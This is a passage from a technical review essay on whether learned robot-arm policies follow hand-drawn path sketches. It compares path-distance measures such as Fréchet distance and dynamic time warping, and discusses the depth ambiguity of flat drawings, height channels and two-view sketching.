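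In a run with the swivel chair, however, the robot had to push the chair with its gripper open, and the policy kept the gripper open as drawn. The training demonstrations with the most similar paths were of moving one object next to another, where the robot closes its gripper when it reaches the first object. So the policy did not simply copy those demonstrations.

This result is encouraging, but it concerns the gripper's fingers more than its route. It also isn't a controlled comparison. The camera showed an office chair instead of a can on a counter, which might be why the policy kept the gripper open. A cleaner test would use the same chair and draw a green circle at the point of contact. If the robot then tried to grasp the chair, the marker must have made the difference.

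In another run, the sketch went all the way down to a bottle. The closest demonstrations were of closing a middle drawer, and in those the gripper didn't go low enough. The arm still went down to the bottle. Cases like this are the strongest evidence of following, because the arm matched the sketch where copying the nearest demonstrations would have failed. But the bottle was in plain view, and a policy that used the circle only as a cue to pick up the bottle would have gone down too.

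The best evidence that the robot's motion depends on the sketch comes from runs in which the researchers changed only the drawing. They call this *prompt engineering*, a term from work with language models, where people reword a request to improve the result instead of retraining the model. Ted Xiao, one of the paper's authors, explained why this is useful in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Robotics Research Update*. If a robot that takes instructions in words reaches 2 centimetres too low because the table is at a new height, rewording "pick up the can" is unlikely to help. With a sketch, a person can draw a slightly different line from the same starting position and see "qualitatively different behavior".

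Gu and colleagues write that such changes are reproducible, but they don't report how many times they repeated any of them, or how the arm's motion changes when the line moves by a known amount. A policy could switch between a few standard motions depending on the drawing. That would look like qualitatively different behaviour, but it wouldn't let the person shift the arm's path by 2 centimetres.

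Gu and colleagues' main example is the apple on the tiered stand. In their conference slides, they label the failed attempt at the top level "Not high enough" and the successful one "Higher peak".

The new drawing clearly made a difference, but it is harder to tell how closely the arm followed the sketches, because there are two plausible explanations for the failure. The arm may have fallen short of the first line, so that the person had to exaggerate the height to get enough of it. In that case, the arm didn't follow the successful sketch exactly either. Alternatively, the arm may have followed the first line quite well, but the line was too low. An apple has to clear the edge of a level before it can come down on it, and a path that leads straight to the final position may not leave room for that.

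The two accounts call for different advice. If the arm falls short, people should learn to overdraw, though somebody would have to measure by how much. If the first line was at fault, they should draw the motion they want and make sure it's physically possible. Comparing the gripper's height in the two runs with its height in the two sketches would show which account is right.

The towel results are a further hint that the line's shape matters. Both versions of RT-Trajectory folded the towel in 75 per cent of runs with hand-drawn sketches and with sketches from video, but in only 0 and 25 per cent with sketches from code. If the policy had recognised the task and folded the towel in its own way, the source of the line should have made little difference. The evidence is weak, because each condition had only about four runs and the circles may also have been in different places.

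### Drawings that had already worked

The 50 and 67 per cent success rates both come from hand-drawn sketches, which the researchers had chosen by trial and error on a separate copy of the policy.

Choosing sketches on a separate copy of the policy avoids the worst kind of selection, which would be to count the lucky runs themselves. But the chosen sketches are still better than a person's first attempts. Suppose half of a person's drawings are good and succeed 70 per cent of the time, while the rest are poor and succeed 10 per cent of the time. If the robot always receives the first drawing, it will succeed in 40 per cent of runs. If the person instead tries up to five drawings on one copy of the policy and passes on the first that works, a new copy will succeed in about 60 per cent of runs, assuming good drawings work equally well on other copies. The extra 20 percentage points come entirely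 from the choice of drawings.

These numbers are invented. Gu and colleagues don't report how many attempts they allowed for each scene or how often the first drawing worked. They note that the tested policies sometimes succeeded in scenes where the search had found no working sketch. So a failure during the search didn't prove that the drawing was bad, because luck or small differences between copies also affected the result.

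The selection may also have affected the comparisons between policies. The search used the version with height, so the sketches may suit that version slightly better than the flat one. RT-1-Goal's goal image was the last frame of the run that had supplied the sketch. That frame presumably showed an unfinished task in scenes where the search never succeeded. The paper describes no comparable search over phrasings for the policies that take words. The selection probably explains some of the gap between 67 per cent and 26 per cent or less, but it would be surprising if it explained all of it.

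The selection has a less predictable effect on adherence, because the search rewarded drawings that got the task done, whether or not the arm stayed on the line. It could have favoured lines close to what the policy would have done anyway, which the arm would appear to follow well, or exaggerated lines, like a peak drawn higher than necessary, which it would appear to follow badly. Even if Gu and colleagues had measured the distance between executed and drawn paths in these runs, the result would describe sketches selected this way, and might not hold for a line that somebody draws once and expects the robot to follow.

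This problem mostly doesn't apply to the sketches made from video, because the researchers describe no trial and error in making them. They marked by hand the moments when the person grasped and released the object, and software produced the rest. The 88 per cent average with those sketches is therefore in one respect more convincing than the 67 per cent, although two of the three tasks, picking and drawer opening, were skills the policy had already been trained on.

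Google DeepMind's blog post calls the sketches added to the training data "visual hints", which fits the evidence better than the caption's claim of close following. Gu and colleagues use the most careful wording in their discussion of the policy's limitations, where they describe it as making a "best effort".

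## How can departure from a sketch be measured?

Gu and colleagues could have applied the Fréchet distance to each run and its sketch. But the Fréchet distance is one of several measures of the distance between two paths, and the choice of measure can change which of two runs counts as closer to the drawing.

### Two runs past a glass

In a view of the table from above, with positions in centimetres, the gripper starts at (0, 0) and should finish at (40, 0). A glass stands between those points at (20, 0). The person's sketch goes around the glass through five points: (0, 0), (10, 0), (20, 10), (30, 0) and (40, 0).

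In run A, the arm makes the same detour but stays 3 centimetres too far up the plan, as it might with a badly calibrated camera. It passes through (0, 3), (10, 3), (20, 13), (30, 3) and (40, 3). In run B, the arm goes straight from start to finish, through (10, 0), (20, 0) and (30, 0), and hits the glass. Most people would say that only A followed the drawing.

The points of the sketch are *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, the points of the run are *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, and ‖*p* − *s*‖ is the straight-line distance between points *p* and *s*.

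The simplest measure is the *endpoint error*, ‖*p*ₙ − *s*ₙ‖, the distance between the two last points. It leaves out everything before the end, so it is 3 centimetres for A and 0 for B. In one navigation test in *RegenHarness* (2026), a robot on a 17.62-metre route was 0.11 metres from the target when its software declared arrival. The paper notes that such endpoint distances are "not path-tracking error".

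The *mean pointwise distance* takes in the whole path:

(1/*n*) Σ ‖*p*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ‖.

Run A is 3 centimetres off at every point, so its mean is 3. Run B is 10 centimetres off at the glass and exactly right at the other four points, so its mean is only 2. Averaging can make a large error look small when the other points are accurate. Squaring the distances before averaging, then taking the square root, gives large gaps more weight. This gives 3 for A and about 4.5 for B, so B now scores worse than A. *Capek 0.5* (2026), which presents a vision-language model for robots, uses this method to score predicted traces against reference traces.

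The mean pointwise distance also depends on timing, because it pairs each point on the arm's path with the same-numbered point on the sketch. Suppose the arm waits at the start for one step and then traces the sketch perfectly. It is one point behind from then on, so its mean distance over the five points is 9.7 centimetres, even though it never leaves the line.

*Dynamic time warping* removes this problem by letting one point pair with several. A pairing γ starts with the two first points, ends with the two last, and at each step moves forward along one path or both. The distance is the smallest total that any such pairing can reach:

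min over γ of Σ ‖*p*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ‖, summed over the pairs (*i*, *j*) in γ.

The late arm now scores 0, which is right if the person only cares about the route. Run A scores 15 and run B scores 10, so a single large excursion can still count for less than a small constant offset. The total also grows with the number of points, so researchers usually divide it by the number of points or pairs, which here gives 3 for run A and 2 for run B.

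The discrete Fréchet distance, which Gu and colleagues used, takes the largest gap in such a pairing instead of the total:

min over γ of max ‖*p*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ‖.

The Fréchet distance is 3 for A and 10 for B. It reflects the size of the excursion but not its duration, so an arm that strays 10 centimetres for a moment gets the same score as one that stays 10 centimetres off the line from start to finish. The related *Hausdorff distance* matches each point with the nearest point on the other path, so it also ignores the order in which the points are visited. If an arm traced the sketch backwards, its Hausdorff distance would be 0 and its Fréchet distance 40.

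Someone who draws a detour around a glass may care more about the robot avoiding the glass than about it following the line exactly. The *minimum clearance* is the smallest distance between the path and the object's centre *o*. It equals min ‖*p* − *o*‖ over every point *p* on the path, including points between the recorded ones, and is 9.2 centimetres for A and 0 for B.

The sketch has a clearance of 7.1 centimetres, at (15, 5), between two drawn points. A program that checked only the drawn points would report 10 centimetres. If the glass and the apple are the same size as before, so that their centres must stay at least 8 centimetres apart, an arm that traced this sketch perfectly would knock the glass, while run A would miss it. A run's clearance doesn't depend on the sketch, so it has to be used alongside a measure of adherence, not in place of one.

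The *side of passage* can be read from the angle through which a line from the glass to the gripper turns during the run:

Θ = Σ ∠(*p*ᵢ − *o*, *p*ᵢ₊₁ − *o*),

where anticlockwise turns are positive. The sketch gives −180 degrees and run A about −163. A detour on the other side would give a positive angle, so the sign shows the side. Run B goes through the centre of the glass and has no side, which should count as a failure. The sign leaves out how wide the detour was, and this flat version can't tell when the arm has passed over the glass instead of around it.

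| Measure | Run A | Run B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint error (cm) | 3 | 0 | B |
| Mean pointwise distance (cm) | 3 | 2 | B |
| Dynamic time warping, summed (cm) | 15 | 10 | B |
| Discrete Fréchet distance (cm) | 3 | 10 | A |
| Minimum clearance from the glass's centre (cm) | 9.2 | 0 | A |
| Side of passage | As drawn | None | A |

### Choices that change the score

Some of these results depend on how many points the researchers compare, and where. *Capek 0.5* spaces the points evenly along each path before computing a Fréchet distance, so that the number of waypoints doesn't affect the result. For the table with the glass, using many evenly spaced points raises run B's mean distance from 2 to about 3.4 centimetres, which is worse than A's. But if the straight parts at either end are longer, so that the run covers 80 centimetres instead of 40, B's mean falls to 2.7 and is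 again better than A's, even though the arm hits the glass in exactly the same way. It is therefore hard to judge a detour from a mean without also knowing how much of the path was easy.

Converting a distance into a score adds another choice. *CosmoH2G* (2026), a paper on transferring hand motions to grippers, divides the time-warping distance by the length of the sequence and converts the result to a similarity *S* = 1 − min(*D*/τ, 1), where the tolerance τ is 20 per cent of the table's width. On a table one metre wide, run A would score 0.85 and run B would score 0.90, even though the arm in run B hit a glass.

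Researchers also differ on whether to divide the error by the size of the motion. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compares arm paths in generated videos with reference paths. It normalises for path length but not for how much space the motion covers, in order to preserve the absolute error and avoid magnifying measurement noise in short motions. The first reason applies to sketches too, since a glass 3 centimetres from the line is equally at risk whether the whole motion covers 10 centimetres or 100.

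These measures require both paths to be in the same coordinates. If the sketch is flat, researchers usually project the robot's path into the camera image and measure there, which leaves out depth. *Towards Spatial Trace with Reasoning in Vision-Language Models for Robotics* (2025) notes that flat traces cannot show whether a path is free of collisions.

### A good score without the sketch

Even with a well-chosen distance measure, a close match between the robot's path and the sketch can't show that the policy used the sketch, because the sketch may have matched the route the policy usually takes.

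This is a practical worry, because policies that succeed at the same task tend to take similar paths. *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compared the paths different VLAs took from the same starting state with the same instruction, on LIBERO tasks about spatial arrangements. The median distance between two policies' paths was 1.2 centimetres when both succeeded and 3.8 centimetres when only one did.

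These policies take instructions in words, so a drawing can't explain why their paths agree. If someone turned one policy's successful run into a sketch, a second policy that never saw the sketch would typically come within about a centimetre of it. On such tasks, even an adherence figure of 1 centimetre would therefore be almost no evidence that a policy had followed its sketch.

An easy safeguard is to also score the policy against a sketch it did not receive. Suppose an arm comes within 2 centimetres of the drawing it was given. If it comes just as close to that drawing when given a different one, the drawing probably made no difference. If it is 15 centimetres away instead, the original result is much stronger evidence that the drawing guided the arm.

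### Changing only the drawing

The full remedy is an intervention test, which changes the sketch and holds everything else fixed. The scene must stay the same because the camera image also affects the motion. The random noise must also stay the same. Many policies generate each movement by refining random numbers, so the same sketch in the same scene can produce different paths.

If τ(*s*, ξ) is the path for sketch *s* and random numbers ξ, and *D* is any of the distances above, the test compares

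*D*(τ(*s*, ξ), τ(*s′*, ξ)) with *D*(τ(*s*, ξ), τ(*s*, ξ′)).

The sketch's effect can be judged by comparing how far the arm's path moves when the sketch changes with how far it moves when only the noise changes. If two opposite drawings move the path by 12 centimetres and new noise moves it by 1, the sketch clearly matters. If new noise moves it by 11, a person who redraws the line will see a different motion but can't attribute much of the difference to the drawing.

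Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Proprioceptive Sketches as Long-Horizon Intent for Generative Action Policies*. Their model produces the next few movements along with its own sketch of the remaining motion, in joint angles instead of image positions. They took one moment from a task in which two robot arms pass a loaf of bread around a barrier, kept the observation and the action noise fixed, and swapped in sketches the model had generated at other moments. Some of these sketches passed in front of the barrier and some behind it.

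They also included a useful control, which was to swap in sketches from another moment that took the same route. Almost any change to a neural network's input changes its output slightly, and a transplanted sketch may fit the moment poorly. The control shows how much of the shift comes from the swap itself. They used 20 sketches of each kind with the same ten sets of action noise, then calculated where the predicted movements would put the tool. (A change of route moved the tool somewhat further than new noise did.)

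No arm moved in this test, which makes the comparison clean but limits what it can establish. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) uses the same approach to test instructions in words. At each recorded state, it generates actions under the original instruction and under altered ones, with the same images, robot state and noise, and never executes the altered actions. This isolates the direct effect of the instruction, whereas in a live run the camera images differ as soon as the paths do, so later differences partly reflect earlier ones.

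But the person who draws a sketch cares about the live run. A shift of 1 centimetre in each short burst of movement could add up to a wide detour, or the policy could correct each shift when it sees the next image. We can't tell from the calculated movements which will happen. On a physical robot, the experimenter also can't restore the scene perfectly, so they have to repeat runs with the same sketch and use the spread to measure chance variation.

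A large effect also doesn't mean the arm moved in the right direction. The simplest check is to score every run against both sketches, *s* and *s′*. Each run should be closer to the sketch it was given than to the other one.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested whether VLAs move in the direction given by worded instructions. They collected failed runs in simulation and repeated each one from the same starting state and random seed, once with a correction such as moving the gripper further left and once with the opposite correction. An arm that ignored the correction's meaning would end up further in the stated direction about half the time. The original VLAs did so about 53 per cent of the time. Versions that Park and colleagues trained on more detailed descriptions of the motion reached about 84 per cent.

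They also reran each failure with a new seed and no correction. Three general-purpose VLAs recovered from 28.2 per cent of their failures without the correction and 12.8 per cent with it. Without these reruns, it would have been easy to credit the corrections for the recoveries that followed them.

A policy that scores 84 per cent on direction may still not take a specified route. In another of their tests, an invisible barrier blocked one side of a carrot, and the instruction stated which side was open. The policies reached and moved the carrot in 52 runs, and the gripper passed over the barrier in all of them. Choosing sides at random should have avoided the barrier about half the time, so the policies' usual approach probably crossed it wherever it stood. This test used language, but a sketch could also nudge the arm in the drawn direction without getting it around an obstacle.

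### What researchers report

Published measures mostly stop short of the distance between a person's drawing and the resulting motion.

Some papers measure how often the robot goes to the right object. Chan and Kao steer a VLA that produces each movement as a series of discrete codes, called action tokens. They replace some of these tokens with ones for the direction the user chose. In one experiment, they placed four blocks around a bowl, told the robot only to pick up "the block", and steered it towards one of them. Their *steering intent rate* is the share of trials in which the robot picked up and placed the intended block. It was 38 per cent when they replaced one token, 100 per cent with two or four, and 94 per cent with six. Picking a block at random would give 25 per cent.

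This is good evidence of control over the target, but any route to the right block counts as a success. Chan and Kao also report *path efficiency*, the straight-line distance to the block divided by the length of the path the arm took, averaged over successful trials. It fell from 0.72 with one token to 0.56 with six, and they saw the arm overshoot more with larger replacements. Efficiency is useful for detecting such wandering, but a deliberate detour also lowers it. For example, the sketch around the glass has an efficiency of 0.83, lower than run B's score of 1.

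Norelius, Feldman and Schwager (2025), in *SketchPlan*, score whether a drone flying from hand-drawn sketches passes obstacles on the intended side. Before each flight, the person who drew the sketch noted whether the drone should pass on the left, on the right, above or below. The drone passed as intended in all five trials on an easy course, four of five on a medium one, and both of the trials it finished on a hard one. The score excludes three other trials on the hard course that the drone failed to finish.

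Norelius and colleagues also report a path distance, which is the sum of the gaps at 100 points between the planned flight and a reference flight. The total of 6.38, presumably in metres, comes to about 6 centimetres per point on paths 3 metres long. People had drawn the sketches to match the reference flights, so the distance comes close to measuring adherence to the sketch. But it leaves out errors in flying the plan and the effect of the filter that steers the drone away from obstacles. On the real courses, that filter moved the planned path by 17 to 30 centimetres.

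Yang and colleagues measure how far an arm's motion departs from a trace generated by a trained network rather than drawn by a person. They calculate the mean pointwise distance between the trace and the arm's actual motion, and for traces with depth they add a weighted depth error at each point. Across six versions of their policy, the scores for flat traces range from 0.12 to 0.25. These scores are evidently not in pixels, and they can't be converted to centimetres. The network produces a new trace from each state, and each score covers only the motion from that state on, so an arm that gradually drifts away from its original route could still score well.

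*Dream.exe* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between commanded and executed paths in more detail. It tests whether a robot could perform the motions shown in videos from generative models. A model receives a picture of a scene and a task, and generates a video of a robot doing the task. Software tracks the gripper in the video, estimates its depth and converts its motion into a three-dimensional path. A controller then follows that path in a simulator, checking the gripper's position at intervals and correcting it.

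Zhao and colleagues tested eleven model variants on 101 tasks. For each variant, they report a normalised time-warping distance between the two paths, and the position and rotation errors that the arm stayed within for 95 per cent of the run. The lowest position error was 3.7 centimetres, for a version of Cosmos Policy, which is trained on robot data and outputs robot actions directly. Wan 2.2, a general video model, had a position error of 485 centimetres. The simulated arm reaches less than a metre, so some of the extracted paths must have led far outside its range.

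A 95th percentile is less sensitive to single glitches than a maximum, but those glitches may be the departures from a sketch that matter. In a ten-second run, the 95th percentile leaves out the worst half-second, which is long enough to knock over a glass. *Dream.exe* again shows that closer tracking does not always mean more success. The version of Cosmos Policy with the lowest error completed 10.2 per cent of the tasks, while SeedDance 2.0, with an error of 99 centimetres, completed 16.5 per cent.

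These errors describe a controller that is given exact positions to reach. They don't show how a learned policy treats a drawing, though the same calculations would work for such a policy.

Other work measures the accuracy of the path before the robot follows it. *MRReP* (2026), which lets people draw routes for a mobile robot in mixed reality, measures how closely the drawings match a line taped to the floor. In *Long-Horizon Manipulation via Trace-Conditioned VLA Planning* (2026), Liu, Cheng and colleagues train a VLA to follow traces from a separate model. They test the predicted traces on trajectory benchmarks and the complete system on whether it finishes its tasks. Neither test measures how closely the arm follows a trace.

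*AnyUser* comes closest to the missing measurement because it compares the robot's path with the user's own sketch. Human evaluators judge whether a household robot completed the task and stayed within a set distance of the drawn path, such as 25 centimetres to either side for mopping a floor and 5 for wiping a table. On the table with the glass, run A would correctly pass and run B would correctly fail under the 5-centimetre limit, but both would pass under the 25-centimetre limit. The share of runs that pass is easy to understand, but it doesn't show whether a typical run strays by 1 centimetre or by 4.

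A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that reports the distance, in centimetres or pixels, between a person's sketch and the path that a robot arm with a learned policy then took. Inference-time policy steering, a 2024 method that pulls a policy's motions towards a person's input, does have its own alignment measure. Similar figures may exist under other names, but the gap probably reflects what researchers have chosen to report, since the distance is easy to measure.

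## What does a flat drawing leave open about the path?

A robot arm can match a flat sketch exactly in the camera image and still be 20 centimetres from where the person meant it to go.

### One pixel, many places

Put a camera's lens at the origin, and let *X* be a point's distance to the right of it, *Y* its height above it and *Z* its distance straight ahead. Counting pixels from the centre of the image, the point appears at

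*u* = *fX*/*Z*, *v* = *fY*/*Z*,

where *f* is the focal length in pixels. Doubling *X*, *Y* and *Z* together changes neither *u* nor *v*. Every point along a straight ray from the lens therefore falls on the same pixel.

Suppose a camera with *f* = 600 looks level across the table from just above its surface. A point 10 centimetres above the camera's axis and 1.0 metre away appears at *v* = 600 × 0.10/1.0 = 60. Points 12 centimetres up and 1.2 metres away, or 14 centimetres up and 1.4 metres away, also appear at 60.

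Suppose a tall glass stands 1.2 metres from the camera, and a person who wants the gripper to pass in front of it draws a line across the glass in the picture. A gripper 1.0 metre from the camera passes in front of the glass, one at 1.2 metres hits it, and one at 1.4 metres passes behind it. All three paths match the drawing exactly. The drawing doesn't fix the depth at any point on the line, so it fits infinitely many paths in space.

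Even with a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is visible at each pixel, the person still draws in two dimensions, as *L2D2* points out. The camera can measure how far away the glass is, but not how far away the person imagined the gripper to be.

Moving the camera helps somewhat. *L2D2* measures the information that a drawing loses as the share of the arm's variation that lies along the camera's line of sight:

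Var(*Z*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Y*) + Var(*Z*)).

If an arm's positions are spread evenly through a space 60 centimetres wide, 40 deep and 30 high, a front camera misses depth, which accounts for 26 per cent of the variance in position. An overhead camera misses height, which accounts for only 15 per cent, but height determines whether an apple clears the rim of a glass.

*L2D2* then trains a network to turn each pixel into a single position in space. The training minimises squared error over positions spread evenly through the workspace, so the network's output for each pixel tends towards the average of all the positions that share it. In the example, if the arm can work between 1.0 and 1.4 metres from the camera, the average is about 1.2 metres, which is where the glass stands. *L2D2* later corrects the mapping with a few physical demonstrations.

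### Adding height to the line

RT-Trajectory's height-aware version puts the missing dimension into the sketch's green channel. At each step, the green value is

(*h* − *h*ₘᵢₙ) / (*h*ₘₐₓ − *h*ₘᵢₙ),

where *h* is the gripper's height relative to the robot's base. A pixel and a height together normally determine one position, because a sloping ray reaches each height only once. The policy doesn't calculate this position. It has to learn what the colours mean from its demonstrations.

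How accurately the user must enter the heights depends on the camera. A 1-centimetre error in height moves the implied position by about 10 centimetres in depth with the level camera described above, but by only 1 centimetre with a camera that looks down at 45 degrees.

Gu and colleagues tested both versions on the seven new skills:

| Skill | Scenes | Flat sketch | Sketch with height |
|---|---|---|---|
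| Place fruit | 12 | 75% | 75% |
| Stand upright and move | 6 | 33% | 50% |
| Move within drawer | 6 | 67% | 100% |
| Restock drawer | 12 | 92% | 67% |
| Pick from chair | 8 | 0% | 38% |
| Fold towel | 4 | 75% | 75% |
| Swivel chair | 10 | 0% | 70% |

The height-aware version had ten more successes in total, and turning the swivel chair accounts for seven of them. If the two versions were equally good at turning the chair, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. The other differences are much less certain. The height-aware version had three more successes at picking from the chair and three fewer at restocking the drawer, and chance could easily produce either difference.

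Gu and colleagues attribute the result for picking from the chair to the difficulty of inferring the right height from a flat line. That is plausible, since a chair seat is lower than the counters in most kitchen demonstrations. But the zeros don't prove that a flat drawing can't work, because the line was chosen using a policy that had height information, and another line might have done better.

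In one pair of runs, the height-aware and flat versions of the policy received the same line in the image, drawn from a path that a language model's code generated. The height-aware version lifted the object, while the flat version pushed it deeper into the scene. When a camera looks down at a surface, things further away appear higher in the picture, so a line that goes up the image can mean "raise it" or "push it away". The flat version's motion therefore also fit its sketch. However, the two versions were trained separately, so they differ in more than the green channel, which encodes height. Giving the height-aware version the same line with different shades of green would be a cleaner test.

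Heights help only if people can supply them. In *L2D2*'s user study, 12 people who had never used such drawing tools tried several of them after five minutes' practice each. They particularly disliked the RT-Trajectory interface, complaining that "specifying the height of keypoints is not clear". In some runs, the robot failed to grasp the block because they had entered the wrong heights. The study used a simplified copy of RT-Trajectory's policy, trained on 160 demonstrations instead of 73,000, so its failures are weak evidence about the original. The complaint about entering heights probably applies to the original too.

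### A depth for every waypoint

A program that draws a path could also supply its depths, but HAMSTER's planner draws only flat paths. It passes them to a separate policy that works on a *point cloud*, a set of coloured points in space measured by a depth camera. Placing a flat path in the cloud requires a depth for each waypoint, and the only depth recorded at that pixel is that of the visible surface. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *3D HAMSTER*, call the result a "graffiti effect" because the path clings to surfaces like paint.

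In the example with the level camera, suppose there is a wall 2 metres away and the person wants the gripper to pass in front of the glass at a steady 1.0 metre from the camera. On either side of the glass, the line lies over the wall, so those waypoints are placed on the wall, at twice the intended height. Where the line crosses the glass, the waypoints are placed on the front of the glass. The resulting path runs along the wall, jumps forward about 84 centimetres to touch the glass, and jumps back. A policy trained on such paths may learn to compensate partly, but the path no longer contains the distance the policy would need.

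Hwang and colleagues' planner outputs each waypoint as (*u*, *v*, *d*), where *d* is its distance from the camera in metres. *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026), which presents another model that plans in this form, notes that leaving out *d* gives the ordinary flat path. The conversion to space reverses the projection:

*X* = *ud*/*f*, *Y* = *vd*/*f*, *Z* = *d*.

For the pixel at *v* = 60, a depth of 1.0 metre gives a height of 10 centimetres, and a depth of 1.2 metres gives 12 centimetres. A rotation and a shift then convert the camera's coordinates to the robot's.

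The planner is a vision-language model that receives a colour image, a depth map and a written instruction. It learned to output waypoints by training on recordings of real and simulated robot motions. A few waypoints provide little training signal about depth, so Hwang and colleagues also have a small decoder reconstruct the whole depth map from the model's depth features, and penalise the errors. The method then adds the waypoints to the scene's point cloud, with colours that show their order and a learned label that distinguishes them from real surfaces.

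They compared three versions of the same policy, which received no path, a flat path from HAMSTER or a path with depth:

| Test | No path | Flat path | Path with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, familiar conditions | 53.8% | 49.5% | 62.9% |
| Simulation, average over all conditions | 36.6% | 38.8% | 44.8% |
| Real arm, pressing buttons | 38% | 60% | 80% |
| Real arm, pouring | 50% | 45% | 68% |
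| Real arm, picking and placing | 30% | 46% | 62% |

The real-arm figures include partial credit, such as 25 per cent for reaching the object, so they aren't rates of finished tasks.

Hwang and colleagues conclude from the first row that flat guidance is worse than none in familiar conditions, but with 11 tasks and 25 runs of each, a gap of 4.3 points is well within chance. The 13.4-point lead of paths with depth over flat ones is harder to attribute to chance. Pouring also improved a great deal, which makes sense because the cup has to be at the right height when it tips.

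Depth may not account for all of 3D HAMSTER's improvement over HAMSTER. Their planners build on different models and training data, so some of the improvement could come from 3D HAMSTER's planner being better at finding the right object. Removing *d* from 3D HAMSTER's own paths would separate the two effects.

The new number can also be wrong. On 148 recorded pick-and-place tasks, the planner put both the grasp and the release within 5 centimetres of the true positions, about the radius of a glass, 41.9 per cent of the time, and within 10 centimetres 65.5 per cent of the time. The model from *RoboBrain 2.5*, which had no depth map, did so 39.2 and 60.1 per cent of the time. The test doesn't check the route between the grasp and the release.

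### Drawing the path twice

A person can also supply the missing dimension by drawing the same motion on a picture from another angle. Suppose a second camera, also with *f* = 600, looks straight down on the table from 1.5 metres above the first camera's axis. The two points that shared a pixel in the level view are about 86 pixels apart in this one.

Zhi, Zhang and Johnson-Roberson (2023), in *Instructing Robots by Sketching*, build a method on this idea, which they call *diagrammatic teaching*. The person sketches the motion a few times on each of two images. The method then recovers a path as follows:

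1. For each image, it estimates how likely the gripper is to be at each pixel at each moment, with time running from 0 at the start of a sketch to 1 at the end.
2. For a given moment, it takes the likely pixels in each image and traces a ray from each one into space.
3. It keeps the places where a ray from one camera comes within a small distance of a ray from the other.
4. It fits a probability distribution over smooth curves to the places it has kept.

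The robot samples a curve from this distribution, adjusts it to start at the gripper's current position, and tracks it. This turns the sketches into an explicit path in space, which a learned policy like RT-Trajectory's never produces. But an arm tracking this path won't adjust its route if somebody moves the glass.

Zhi and colleagues checked the recovered paths with a test that others could copy. In three simulated scenes, a user drew the motion from three viewpoints. The method used the drawings from two of them, and the researchers projected its average path into the third view and measured the Fréchet distance to the drawings there. That distance was between 3.1 and 5.3 per cent of the image's width. In an image 640 pixels wide from a camera like the one above, this is about 3 to 6 centimetres at 1 metre from the camera. In the two scenes where the comparison is clearest, a straight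 line between the true ends was nearly twice as far off.

These are distances between a person's drawings and the path a program planned from them, so they leave out any error the arm makes in following that path. They include the person's inconsistency, since nobody draws the same motion identically from three angles.

The method's weak point is that the two drawings can be inconsistent. A pixel from each drawing gives four numbers for three unknowns, and the extra number serves as a check on whether the drawings agree. If the lines disagree too much, the rays don't meet and the method finds no points to fit. The method will also pair the wrong parts of the motion if a person lingers near the glass in only one of the drawings.

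*Sketch-to-Skill* (Yu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) replaces the geometry with a neural network that turns two sketches, ideally from viewpoints at right angles, into a smooth curve in space. A network tolerates small mismatches between the sketches better, but it also returns a curve even when they describe different motions. In *L2D2*'s user study, people used this method to teach a robot to move a block to a bin, but their paired drawings were often misaligned and the resulting paths were poor.

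Models have the same difficulty, since paths predicted separately in two camera views may each look sensible but not show the same path in space. *3DWay* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model to mark matching waypoints in both views, then computes their positions in space from the camera rays through them. On ten simulated tasks absent from training, the robot succeeded in 64 per cent of runs. When the model learned and predicted each view separately, success fell to 22 per cent.

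One drawing is enough when the task determines the depth. In *Diagrammatic Teaching of Orbitally Stable Systems*, Zhi, Zhang and Johnson-Roberson (2023) use a single sketch to teach a robot to approach a surface and repeat a looping motion on it. For a job like wiping a table, the person wants the path to lie on the surface, so the depth of the surface beneath the line is the right depth.

### What a curve in space leaves out

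Even a perfect curve in space gives the position of only one point on the gripper.

A flat drawing doesn't specify which way the gripper is turned. If the gripper extends 3 centimetres from its centre towards the glass when edge-on and 7 centimetres when broadside, a curve that passes 5 centimetres from the glass is safe only when the gripper is edge-on. *L2D2* has sliders for setting three angles at chosen points on the line. Huang and colleagues' waypoints contain no orientation, so a robot that executes them directly always grasps from above. The simulated tasks in that test were ones where grasping from above works.

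A flat drawing also doesn't show how fast the arm should move. The colours in RT-Trajectory and 3D HAMSTER show the order of the points, and diagrammatic teaching stretches every sketch to the same length of time. An arm could trace the same curve at 1 metre per second or at a quarter of that speed. If it can slow down by 2 metres per second every second, it needs 25 centimetres to stop from the faster speed but less than 2 centimetres from the slower one.

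A flat path also can't show how hard to press, as *HAMSTER* acknowledges, and adding depth doesn't change this. The same stroke across a table could polish it or scratch it, depending on the force.

The drawn curve also leaves open how the rest of the arm moves. RT-Trajectory's robot has seven joints, one more than it needs to hold its gripper in a given position and orientation, so its elbow can swing while the gripper stays still. The gripper could follow the curve perfectly while the elbow knocks a glass off the table. Zhi and colleagues suggest letting users sketch regions that the elbow must not enter, but leave this to future work.

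Finally, a line has no width, so it doesn't show how far the arm may stray. The distribution in diagrammatic teaching does have a width at each moment, but that width reflects how much the person's sketches varied, not how much deviation is allowed. If someone draws three shaky lines past the glass, the band will be wide there even though it needs to be narrow.

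## Do newer models act on the path they are given?

Researchers can test whether a robot acts on a path by checking which object the arm goes to, what route it takes, or only whether it finishes the task. They have tested recent models mostly on the choice of object and task completion, and these results are easy to mistake for evidence about the route.

### A choice between two bowls

To test whether a drawn line can redirect MolmoAct, Lee and colleagues placed a clean bowl and a dirty bowl in front of the robot. They gave an instruction that fitted both, such as "pick up the bowl", and the model predicted a trace towards one of them. A user then marked a path to the other bowl with five points on the camera image.

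The MolmoAct paper also reports attempts to redirect the robot with words alone, using instructions from ten participants, such as "pick up the bowl with tissue". It includes the same test on π0-FAST, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. In 15 trials per method, MolmoAct scored 75 per cent with a drawn line and 42 per cent with words, while π0-FAST scored 13 per cent with words.

A strength of the test is that the line leads to the bowl the model had not chosen. An arm that ignored the line would mostly go to the wrong bowl and score nothing, so the line clearly made a difference.

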